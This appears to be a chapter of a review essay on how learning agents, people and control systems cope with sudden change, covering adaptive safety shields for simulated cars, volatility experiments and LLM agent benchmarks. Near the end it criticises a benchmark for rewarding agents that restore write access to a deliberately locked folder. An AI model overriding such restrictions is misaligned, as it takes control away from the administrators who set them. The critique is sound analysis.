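All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor's knowledge goes out of date, the guarantees still hold but offer less protection, just as a conservative bandit algorithm becomes less safe when its default action gets worse.

The waiting example shows how the mentor's lag adds to the agent's delay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the situation has reset since the mentor last checked it, and a 36% chance that it resets while the agent waits for an answer. If the penalty for delay is 3, asking is still better than acting at once when only one of these risks is present. With both, the chance that the answer still applies is only 45% ($0.70 \times 0.64$). Asking is then worth −1.04, slightly less than the −1 from acting at once.

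A mentor who lags behind the world can still be useful if the agent lags further. Suppose standing still loses nothing, a question takes staff time worth 1, and there is a 60% chance that the agent's own information has expired. Acting on that information is worth 1.7 on average. If the mentor's answer has a 30% chance of being out of date when the agent acts on it, asking is worth 2.35 after subtracting the staff time. If that chance is 50%, asking is worth only 1.25. The agent therefore has to compare its own lag with the mentor's, but a high adaptation ratio reflects only the agent's lag.

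Having several mentors helps if they fall behind at different times. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) describes a system that tracks how the quality of several experts changes from one regime to another. When it consults one expert, it also updates its estimates of the others, including those who are temporarily unavailable. Its performance guarantee holds even if the best expert changes every round, but only if the system's model predicts these changes accurately, which is hard in an unfamiliar crisis. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) measures regret against the best fixed strategy for deferring, which can itself perform badly if every expert is behind.

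More mentors can also weaken safety. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent competes with the best of its mentors, so adding one can only raise the standard for its performance. But its safety guarantee covers only actions that all the mentors avoid. If a single mentor following outdated rules takes a dangerous action, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

If live answers come too late, a designer can ask the mentor some questions in advance. Waymo's rule of treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop is one such answer, and a car can apply it without waiting for anyone. Answers given in advance can become outdated, so they work best for rules that stay the same even when road conditions change quickly.

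## Simulation experiments: caution tied to adaptation speed

Theory does not show whether an agent would do better in practice by computing its own adaptation ratio and becoming more cautious whenever the ratio rose above 1. Tomashevskiy, of McMaster University, built this rule into simulated cars in two papers from May and July 2026. The cars learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. In both papers, a car must merge onto a motorway while the traffic around it keeps changing.

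### A ratio that a car can compute

The July system, ASASC-NS, compresses the last few moments of driving into a short list of numbers, the context. A neural network learns to make this summary by predicting what happens next, so the context reflects how dense the traffic is and how aggressively others drive. A second network forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The adaptation ratio is the distance between the current context $\hat\kappa_t$ and this forecast, divided by the capacity $C$, the size of shift from which the car has recovered before:

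$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert \hat\kappa_{t+10} - \hat\kappa_t \rVert}{C}.$$

The car responds to a high ratio by tightening its safety limits. It predicts a risk for each action from possible collisions, the gaps to other cars and the time left before a crash. It may take an action only if this risk is at most

$$\tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1).$$

The limit stays at its normal value $\tau_0$ up to a ratio of 1. Above 1 it falls, and $\lambda$ sets how steeply. Suppose $\tau_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. At a ratio of 2 the limit is 0.3, so the car must reject an action with a predicted risk of 0.4 that it would normally accept. At a ratio of 3.5 the limit reaches zero, and the car must reject every action with any predicted risk.

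A shield, which filters the learner's actions before they reach the controls, enforces the limit. If an action fails the test, the shield replaces it with the permitted action that has the lowest predicted risk. If no action is permitted, the shield falls back on the action with the lowest predicted risk overall. The least risky permitted action is also the least risky overall, so the shield always chooses the same action, and the ratio affects only when it takes over.

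The full version of ASASC-NS also changes what the car learns by subtracting a penalty from the reward for risky actions during training. The penalty grows as the ratio rises above 1.

Tomashevskiy's theorems do not show that caution should begin at a ratio of 1. One theorem proves that replacing a rejected action with the least risky one does not raise the predicted risk, but this holds for any limit, even a fixed one. Another bounds the probability of a violation by $\alpha + L\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the probability before the shift, $\delta$ is the size of the shift, and $L$ is the sensitivity of safety to it. This bound rises steadily with the size of the shift and does not include the capacity $C$.

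### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio's numerator counts only change that the car forecasts. Before an unexpected jump in traffic, the forecast stays close to the current context, so the ratio stays low. After the jump, the car updates its context and forecast together, so the ratio can remain low while the learner is performing at its worst. A predictable change counts in full, even if the car has already learned to drive in the coming conditions.

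The bottom half of the ratio has a different problem, which is that it ignores shifts from which the car did not recover. Tomashevskiy estimates the capacity as a high quantile of the sizes of training shifts after which the violation rate over the next 1,000 steps stayed below a tolerated level. Suppose training includes 100 shifts of size 1, of which 90 end in recovery, and 100 of size 2, of which only 30 do. The 120 recoveries include 30 of size 2, so their 90th percentile is 2. A forecast shift of size 2 then gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the limit unchanged, although the car failed to recover from 70% of such shifts. Counting the failures at each size would correct this.

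### Violations in simulated traffic

In the July experiment, traffic switched at random between regimes with different density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. Tomashevskiy trained four versions of the same learner for 20,000 steps, each with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation.

| | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch |
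|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
| Training penalty only | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Shield only | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| Shield and penalty | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

The full method had 36% fewer early violations than the plain learner. It also had fewer than the shield alone, but that difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.034 to 0.054 for the full method, 0.039 to 0.063 for the shield alone). The shield alone did best on the other two measures.

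These results do not isolate the effect of the ratio, because the experiment did not include a shield with a constant limit. Such a shield might have prevented just as many violations, since the tested shield enforces the normal limit $\tau_0$ even when the ratio is below 1.

The time scales also seem poorly suited to the test's purpose. A regime continues with a probability of 0.5 at each step, so it lasts two steps on average, and the 1,000 steps after a switch contain about 500 more switches. The "early" figure is therefore close to an average over the whole run and is a poor measure of recovery from a change. The plain learner's early and late rates are almost equal. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that further switches may fall within these windows. The capacity has the same problem because it depends on recovery over 1,000 steps.

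Such rapid switching can change what the ratio measures. If the car updates its context at every step and each new regime is random, the current regime is almost no help in predicting the one ten steps later, so the best forecast is always close to the average regime. The ratio would then measure how unusual the present traffic is rather than how fast traffic is changing.

Some of the published figures also conflict with their definitions. The worst 1,000 steps of a run can't have a lower violation rate than the average of many 1,000-step windows from the same run. Yet for the shield alone, the worst rate is 0.034, below the early average of 0.051. The version with only the training penalty has the same problem. Either the columns come from different runs or window lengths, or at least one contains an error.

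Tomashevskiy also tried slower switching, up to an average of 100 steps per regime. The full method had fewer early violations than the plain learner at all five speeds. If falling behind were the main danger, this advantage should have grown steadily as switching became faster, but it did not. The July paper does not include the reward for driving well, and a car that rarely merges can also have few violations.

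### Fixed limits and adaptive limits

The earlier paper from May, Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), does report reward and includes a comparison with fixed limits. Its system, LILAC+, allows an action only if it passes three tests. The first sets minimum gaps and maximum closing speeds according to present and forecast traffic. The second tightens these when the adaptation ratio exceeds 1. The third spreads a safety budget $B$ over the remaining $N$ steps, with less for each step when the forecast risk $R$ or the ratio is high:

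$$\tau_t = \frac{B}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R + \beta \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1)}.$$

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and no forecast risk, the car may use 0.1 per step. If $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a forecast risk of 1 halves this to 0.05, and a ratio of 2 on top of that reduces it to 0.033.

Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with the same learner under fixed limits and with no limits at all, over 30 runs in fast-changing traffic.

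| | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| Adaptive limits (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.7 |

LILAC+ prevented 163.6 violations. Fixed limits alone, which did not depend on how fast the traffic was changing, prevented 160.3, or 98% as many.

The last 2% also required giving up much more reward per violation prevented. Fixed limits gave up 58 units of reward to prevent 160 violations, or 0.36 per violation. The adaptive limits gave up another 9.8 to prevent 3.2 more, or about 3 per violation. That is worthwhile if a violation is a near-crash but not if it is a slightly short gap, so the choice depends on the stakes, as in the risk view. One result does favour adaptation. LILAC+ had fewer violations than the fixed limits while keeping about 5% less clearance, so the improvement did not come from keeping a greater distance. However, the comparison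 does not include stricter fixed limits that give up as much reward as the adaptive ones.

The reported spread is also puzzling. Tomashevskiy gives a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs for the average of 1.55 violations. If each run has a whole number of violations, an average of 1.55 requires a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. A value of 0.01 is possible only if each run's figure is itself an average over thousands of episodes, or if the 0.01 measures something other than the spread across runs.

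Measuring the adaptation ratio's contribution would require comparing LILAC+ with a version that lacks only the ratio. Tomashevskiy tested versions with only some of the three mechanisms and reports that the full combination had the fewest violations. But the paper shows these results only in a graph, without giving the numbers, and even a version without the second test could still use the ratio through the budget formula. The share of the last 3.2 violations that the ratio prevented is therefore unknown.

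LILAC+ estimates capacity more optimistically than the July method does. It uses the largest recent shift after which the car returned to permitted driving without the fallback, so one lucky recovery can set the estimate. LILAC+ can also underestimate capacity. Tighter limits make the fallback more frequent and recoveries without it rarer. When there is no recent recovery of this kind, LILAC+ assumes a low capacity, which raises the ratio and tightens the limits again, much like the turn-off phenomenon. The car also reads the traffic state directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do.

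A shield can reduce collisions without using an adaptation ratio. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) tested a shield that divides the remaining safety budget by the remaining steps and lowers the result when traffic is dense or its density has just changed. It responds to changes in the world but not to how fast the car can adapt. Across four driving tasks, each tested with steady traffic and three levels of change, the shield cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The paper compared the shield only with an unshielded learner, so here too a constant limit might have achieved much of the improvement.

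### Caution from forecast errors

A September follow-up, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), bases caution on how well the car can forecast instead of on the ratio. Traffic conditions now change only between episodes, so the car has time to recognise them. The car forecasts the next conditions and draws a region around the forecast, wide enough to have contained a chosen share of recent outcomes, such as 90%. Before acting, it simulates many short sequences of steering and braking and accepts only those that should keep a safe distance under all the conditions in that region.

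The safe distance grows with the car's speed. If it is 5 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second needs 35 metres. When forecasts get worse, the region the car must avoid widens and fewer manoeuvres pass the safety check, so the car becomes more cautious. Fast but predictable change does not have this effect, which fits the view that caution should depend on risk better than the view that it should depend on the speed of change.

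Tomashevskiy reports far fewer collisions with this method, including at levels of change outside the training range. It also generally worked on road layouts the car had not seen in training. The method is weakest when the pattern breaks suddenly, because the width of the region is based on recent errors. The region is too narrow at first and widens only as new errors accumulate.

### Updating less often

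Earlier researchers treated an agent's speed as something to choose, rather than a fixed limit that calls for caution. In *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lee, Ding and colleagues asked how long an agent should train between encounters with a changing world. Their example is a robot that has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box. If it looks at the box every second, it gets ten observations, with time for only one training update after each. If it looks every three seconds, it gets four observations, with time for three updates after each. Looking less often gives the robot more training in how to act, but a poorer forecast of where the box will be.

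They derive a training time that balances the two errors. In a world that doesn't change, the agent should spend all the available time training. In one class of changing worlds, each doubling of the world's speed shortens the best training time by the same amount. They tested the idea on simulated robots whose desired direction of movement kept swinging back and forth. Of five training times, the second longest, 152 training steps per encounter, did about best.

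Lee and colleagues also compared their method, which forecasts the next environment, with a similar one that only reacts. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the forecasting method led by 5.2 points at the slowest of five speeds of change and had no lead at the fastest. On a hopping robot, it had no lead at the slowest speed and led by 5.6 points at the fastest. The benefit of forecasting therefore depended on the task as well as the speed of change.

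A year later, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, had agents stop learning for part of the time. They give the example of a recommender system that can predict that a user's taste will switch from one item to another, but not when. A system that moves to the new item at once loses reward until the user's taste changes, and one that moves too slowly loses reward afterwards. Moving part of the way and then pausing limits both losses.

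Lee and colleagues proved that some amount of pausing updates lowers an upper bound on regret when the world changes, but not when it stays the same. Lowering this bound does not guarantee lower regret, so the experiments matter more. Two simulated robots had to match a target speed that rose and fell over time. The researchers let them update their behaviour in 10% to 100% of training rounds, under 36 combinations of other settings. Updating in every round did not reliably bring the highest reward.

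This result complicates using the adaptation ratio as an alarm. An agent that pauses adapts more slowly, so its ratio rises, yet it may earn more reward because it stops adjusting to a forecast that could be wrong. These experiments measured only reward, and the 2023 paper leaves safety guarantees to future work.

### Cautious only where knowledge is old

The cars in Tomashevskiy's experiments apply one ratio to every action they consider at a given moment. But a change in the world rarely makes all of an agent's knowledge equally doubtful. In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that is cautious only about situations it has not yet relearned. The agent is told that its world has changed, but not how, and it keeps its model of the old world while it learns a model of the new one.

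The ADA-MCTS algorithm plans by simulating many possible sequences of moves. At each simulated move, it checks whether the new model predicts the result with about as much certainty as the old model did, and whether the new world seems no more random than the old one. If both are true, it draws the result from the new model. Otherwise, it assumes the worst result possible under the old model. As the agent gathers experience, it becomes less cautious in one part of the world after another.

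Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS in three small grid worlds with holes or a cliff. Originally, a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. The table shows the average reward after that percentage changed, for ADA-MCTS and for two planners that kept using a model learned before the change.

| World and new share of moves that go as intended | Ordinary planning | Always assuming the worst | ADA-MCTS |
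|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 40% | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Frozen lake, 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Cliff, 40% | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Cliff, 100% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Bridge, 40% | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Bridge, 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

In 17 of the 18 settings, ADA-MCTS earned more than the planner that always assumed the worst. It beat ordinary planning in 12 and lost to it in five, including all three worlds where every move went as intended. The bridge has holes on both sides and no safe route, so caution helped little there even when the ground was slippery.

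Part of ADA-MCTS's lead over constant pessimism may come from better search, because the pessimistic planner could look only three moves ahead. To check this, Luo and colleagues also tested a version of their own search that always assumed the worst. It did much better than ordinary planning on the lake and the cliff when the ground was very slippery, but ADA-MCTS overtook it as moves became more reliable. ADA-MCTS needed about four to seven seconds per decision, which is far too long for a car in traffic, though it doesn't matter in a grid world that stays still between moves.

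The change from 70% to 40% is the same size as the change from 70% to 100%, so a ratio based on the size of a change would treat them alike. But on the lake, ordinary planning with the old model is disastrous after the first change and nearly perfect after the second. An agent that can't tell which change has happened, and thinks both equally likely, would expect a reward on the lake of 0.05 from ordinary planning, 0.11 from always assuming the worst, and 0.60 from being cautious only where it has not yet relearned.

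## Experiments with people and language models: noticing change

Luo and colleagues told the planner on the frozen lake that its world had changed, but few systems are told this. A system usually has to infer it from results that are worse or stranger than expected, and until it does, it has no reason to adapt or be careful. For about two decades, psychologists have studied how people notice change, and in 2026 several groups ran related tests on language models.

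### How people adjust their learning

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) asked 18 people to guess repeatedly whether a blue or a green rectangle would be correct. Each rectangle showed the reward for a right guess, and people sometimes picked the less likely colour because its reward was larger. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, and the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the people had the volatile phase first. The researchers then estimated each person's learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error that the person adds to their previous prediction to make the next one.

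People learned faster in the volatile phase. Their average learning rates were within one standard error of those of an ideal statistical learner that saw the same results. This learner estimates both the odds and how changeable the world is. Fifteen trials after the first reversal, it was still unsure whether anything had changed. After 25 more trials, it was confident about the new odds, but it now expected further changes and would have reacted faster to the next one.

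*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports that people's learning rates rose with volatility, averaging 0.39 when nothing changed, 0.55 at low volatility and 0.75 at high volatility. After a sudden jump, a person with a rate of 0.39 needs three trials to correct about three quarters of the error, while a person with a rate of 0.75 needs one.

*A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) describes an experiment that measured learning rates directly, which Nassar and three colleagues first published in 2010. Twenty-eight people predicted the next number in a sequence and then moved their prediction part of the way towards the number that appeared. The numbers varied around a mean that jumped without warning every 25 trials on average. Their standard deviation was between 5 and 35, depending on the block. A jump of 50 is obvious when the standard deviation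 is 5 but easy to miss when it is 35.

People's learning rates rose after unexpectedly large errors and then declined slowly. Some people reacted strongly to new numbers throughout, and others mostly ignored them. In a later experiment, Nassar raised people's arousal in a way unrelated to the task, and their learning rates changed too, so how fast people learn depends partly on factors that give them no information about the world.

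### Change or noise

A surprising result can mean that the world has changed, or it can be a fluke. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, point out that these explanations call for opposite responses. Real change, which psychologists call volatility, makes old data less relevant, so a learner should give new results more weight, whereas noise makes each new result less informative, so a learner should give it less. People and AI systems usually have to estimate volatility and noise from the same data, even though both make results more variable.

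The two worlds in the table look equally variable, because the difference between consecutive results has a variance of 20 in both (the drift variance plus twice the noise variance). The error is the average squared error after each observation.

| | Drift per step | Noise | Best learning rate | Error at that rate | Error at the other world's best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly change | 18 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 11.9 |
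| Mostly noise | 2 | 9 | 0.37 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

Mistaking noise for change makes a learner's error 2.4 times as large as necessary, and mistaking change for noise makes it more than twelve times as large. These factors would differ with other numbers.

A learner has to see whether a surprise lasts to tell the two worlds apart. Piray and Daw note that volatility makes successive results more strongly correlated, while noise weakens the correlation. In the noisy world above, the next result reverses 45% of any jump on average, compared with only 5% in the drifting world. The learner therefore needs more results before it can judge a surprising one, and it may have to act before they arrive.

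The same confusion can distort an adaptation ratio. A system that mistakes noise for change will overestimate how fast the world is changing and become needlessly cautious. If it makes the opposite mistake, it can fall behind while its ratio still looks low.

People find it hard to tell volatility from noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose between two shapes that brought wins and losses of different sizes, and varied volatility and noise separately. People learned faster when volatility was high, as they should. Noise had no consistent effect, and when volatility was low, more noise made people learn faster, which is the wrong response. Pulcu and Browning reproduced this pattern by making an ideal learner's estimates of volatility and noise coarser. They conclude that people try to separate the two but don't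 do it precisely enough.

*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) found better performance in a much larger group of 2,532 people, who tried to catch bags of coins that a hidden bird dropped. On average, they learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when there was more noise. The instructions had explained that the bird moves and that wind blows the bags off course, so they knew from the start that either could cause a surprise. This may explain the better result, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Even so, 349 people (14%) clearly treated noise as change, and 315 (12%) treated change as noise.

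### Faster learning without more caution

These experiments measured how fast people learn and gave them few ways to be cautious. In Behrens and colleagues' task, a cautious person could prefer the more likely colour to the larger reward. Their model has a parameter for this preference, but they compared the stable and volatile phases only by learning rate. When they also ran the task with 18 people in a brain scanner, people's choice of a less likely colour for a larger reward did not depend on how volatile the world seemed. This gives no sign that volatility made people more careful, but the researchers were checking for other explanations of brain activity, not testing caution.

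Experimenting less is another form of caution. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, higher volatility raised people's learning rates but had no detectable effect on how consistently they chose the option they rated higher. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* measured both learning rate and how much less people valued later rewards, which is one way to allow for an uncertain future. The two measures were not significantly correlated at any level of volatility, but with 20 participants the study could have detected only a strong correlation.

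The best evidence of something like caution comes from a second version of Nassar's task, in which people also marked a range around each prediction so that they were 85% sure the range would contain the next number. They became less certain after a jump and marked wider ranges, then regained confidence as they learned. A range that was too wide earned fewer points, so people gave up some reward for safety. But they could not choose a safe default or ask anyone for help.

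In Fang and Piray's questionnaires, people who treated noise as change scored higher on anxiety and depression than people who treated change as noise, while the second group scored higher on a scale based mainly on gambling. A person's group explained only about 1% of the variation in either score, and a questionnaire about worry does not measure how carefully someone acts.

The world in the two classic tasks also changed slowly enough for people to follow, so neither experiment shows what people do when they can't keep up. Even a learning rate of 0.2 corrects nine tenths of an error in about ten trials, while Behrens's reversals came every 30 or 40 trials and Nassar's jumps came every 25 on average. With that learning rate, the adaptation ratio is about 0.3 in Behrens's task and 0.4 in Nassar's.

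### When one assumption fails

Language models learn many expectations in training. An agent that saves its work in a familiar folder assumes, without being told, that the folder accepts new files. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when one such assumption stops being true. It uses terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer to do anything from processing files to machine learning.

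Their system, AGNI, first has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve a task several times and identifies conditions that the solutions rely on but that aren't in the instructions. It then changes one of these conditions, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the final test. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one works, and GPT-5.5 still succeeds at least once.

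Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each original and changed task. On the largest of three test sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. On the other two sets, it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. A model's success rate on the original tasks was a poor predictor of how well it adapted. On the largest set, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks but only 61.9% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 89.4% and 74.2%.

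An agent may fail because it never notices that something has changed, notices a problem but can't identify the cause, or identifies the cause but doesn't revise its plan. To distinguish these failures, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the attempts on the largest set. The table shows how far two models got on the changed tasks.

| Share of attempts | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
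| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised the change about equally often, but Grok 4.20 frequently failed to find the cause. Even when it revised its plan, it failed about a quarter of the time. Once GPT-5.5 had recognised the change, it completed the task more than nine times out of ten. In roughly three quarters of GPT-5.5's failures, it never recognised the change. If other strong models are similar, noticing change will become the main obstacle as models improve. However, the comparison favours GPT-5.5 because AGNI discards every changed task that GPT-5.5 never solves.

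Agents that adapted well took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals. The weakest three took less than one extra turn and more often repeated an approach that had already failed. More reasoning between steps usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

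When the instructions described exactly what had changed, the models regained an average of 72% of the success they had lost. This suggests that a model would gain less from knowing only that its knowledge is old. A model can compare the end of its training data with today's date to work out how long the world has had to change, but not which of its assumptions no longer hold.

Ordinary training on terminal tasks raised the success of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones. When Singh and colleagues replaced half the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, success on new changed tasks rose to 29.5%. It reached 37.9% when the model also had to label each action during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for using these labels well helped little or made the results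 worse.

### Rules that drift during the task

In AGNI, the change has already happened when the agent starts. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a rule that the agent has had time to learn. The agent takes on a role in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing and handles cases in batches. For each case, it picks one of four actions, ranging from mild to strong intervention. A hidden rule determines the best action based on a few of the case's features. Before each batch, the agent can make up test cases, called probes, and see how well every action would work on them. At some point, without warning, one of the features in the rule is replaced by a new one, and the effect of another is reversed.

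Wang and colleagues score accuracy on a scale where random choices get 0 and perfect choices get 100. All eight models they tested scored below 70. The six that had learned the rule reasonably well lost 27 points on average in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level, so they could not fully adapt to one change of this size in the time they had. The table shows five of the eight models. Change recognition measures how well an agent's descriptions of the rule before and after the change captured what had changed, with 100 for a perfect answer.

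| | Accuracy score | Old probes repeated after the change | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 10.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 7.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 16.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 5.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 0.7 | 10.0 |

In one way this problem is easier than the one people face in volatility experiments, because the results contain no noise and the same case always gives the same result until the rule changes. If an agent repeats an old probe and gets a different result, the rule must have changed. A given model tended to recognise changes better in episodes where it repeated more probes. But repetition was not enough, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated the most probes and recognised changes less well than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

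Many agents did not notice the change at all. In 36% of the relevant episodes, they described the rule identically before and after it changed, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 66%. Agents also learned more easily that a new feature mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. They identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 18% of episodes, and identified the reversal but missed the replacement in only 4%. Missing a reversal can be especially harmful because the agent then pushes in the wrong direction, as the controller of the wood-chip refiner did.

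Gathering more evidence did not help by itself. When Wang and colleagues made agents use more probes, the average number of different probes rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Accuracy rose by 9 points when agents could look back at all their past cases and results, except for Qwen3.8-27B, which did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that old evidence can mislead a model that doesn't check whether it still holds. Asawa and colleagues likewise found that agents kept their early beliefs about a database after it had changed.

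The four actions range from mild to strong, so this test could also show whether agents choose milder ones when their results get worse. The published scores cover only how good the choices were and how well agents understood the rule.

### Several kinds of change at once

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, combined several difficulties in one game. A language model controls a player that moves around a small grid, collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. The model sees only the squares near the player, and sometimes sees them wrongly. Hazards spread across the grid. Conditions such as the reliability of movement change every 25 steps, the game moves the player to another square every 50 steps, and the player's abilities change every 100 steps. The instructions include a warning that the world may change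 and that observations may be misleading.

Each of the five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2 won 48% of its games on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, and Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. Qwen3 won one game in total.

We can probably learn less about adaptation from these figures than the design suggests. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so many must have ended before the first shift in conditions. Apart from Qwen3's single win, no model's wins on any grid averaged more than about 85 steps, so most wins ended before the player's abilities changed. Finishing early was a way to avoid change rather than adapt to it, which fits the urgency view.

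The researchers also tested some of the difficulties one at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, so one lucky game could raise a success rate by 20 percentage points. For instance, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, but there were too few games to conclude that such disruption helps.

In the main games, a player could spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares before moving. Among the four stronger models, GPT-5 mini did this most in the early steps. Penalties lowered a player's score, and GPT-5 mini averaged −2 in its wins on the largest grid, while the other three averaged between −9 and −28 in theirs. But it won fewer games than those three on both smaller grids. Its caution may have led to fewer penalties but also fewer wins, though the scores exclude all lost games.

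### What small stakes leave out

Little was at stake in these experiments. Nassar's participants earned between $8 and $15 per session, and a language model that fails a benchmark task only gets a lower score. The payment rules also gave people little reason for caution. In Nassar's prediction task, the right answer was the best estimate of the next number, however uncertain, as it was for the shop. Someone who learned faster after a jump but acted no more carefully was therefore responding correctly. We can learn little from that behavior about what the same person should do at a flooded underpass.

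The tests also show the next number, case or command result only after the person or model has acted, so thinking longer carries no penalty. GPT-5.4-mini's improvement with more reasoning might shrink or disappear if files kept changing while the model was thinking.

AGNI even penalises caution, because an agent succeeds only if it completes the original task. An agent that stops and reports an unexpected restriction fails. Singh and colleagues give restoring write access to a read-only folder as an example of successful adaptation, but if an administrator had locked the folder on purpose, the agent should have asked first. An agent could score highly on such a test because it diagnoses problems well or because it readily overrides restrictions, and these would have very different consequences in a hospital's computer system.

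An experiment on caution would need an option to decline and losses large enough to make declining the better choice in some cases. Suppose a person is 95% sure which of two switches is safe, but the switches may swap before the person acts. A right choice wins £1, a wrong one loses £9, and declining is free. The person should act only if the chance of being right is above 90%. With a 2.5% chance of a swap, the chance of being right is 93%, so the person should act. With a 10% chance of a swap, it falls to 86%, so the person should decline. If a wrong choice lost only £1, the person should act in both cases.

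Noisier evidence could also lower the chance of being right to 86% in a slow-changing world, and the best choice would then be the same as in the fast-changing world. Comparing how often people or language models decline in the two worlds would show whether they respond to the speed of change itself or only to the risk it creates.

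## Deployed systems that met sudden change

In most experiments on noticing change, a wrong answer meant a lower score or a smaller payment. Much more was at stake when sudden changes affected an aircraft, a home-buying business, a hospital warning system and a fleet of driverless taxis. The aircraft's controller adjusted itself in flight, while the other three systems depended largely on people to adjust them.

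### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that a bomber released at about 45,000 feet. On its highest flights, it climbed almost out of the atmosphere and glided back, all in about 12 minutes. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top, but their effect grew quickly on the way down, so a controller had to keep changing its gain, which is how strongly it corrects a given error.

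A simplified version shows the danger. If $g$ is the gain, $b$ the effect of the control surfaces and $e$ the error, then after one correction

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - gb)\,e.$$

When $gb = 1$, the correction removes the error. If $b$ triples before the controller lowers $g$, the error doubles and changes sign at every step, so the aircraft swings wider and wider.

One of the three X-15 aircraft set its gain automatically. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised the gain until the control loop oscillated slightly, a sign that the gain was close to its highest stable value, and lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. It needed no readings of speed, altitude or air density. The small oscillation served as a permanent test signal, so there was no danger of turn-off.

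The controller's gain was off its ideal value most of the time, but pilots usually didn't notice. During re-entry, the controller steadied the aircraft earlier than the fixed settings on the other two X-15s did, and NASA considered it superior for flights out of the atmosphere.

The method failed when something hid or imitated the oscillation. Slack in the mechanical linkages hid small oscillations, so the gain sometimes stayed too high during re-entry. Electrical noise looked like oscillation and lowered the gain, once so far that the pilot switched to manual control. Large commands could overload the electronics and hide the oscillation, causing the gain to rise past the stable limit. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so the pilot briefly lost roll control on two flights when pitch corrections used up all their movement.

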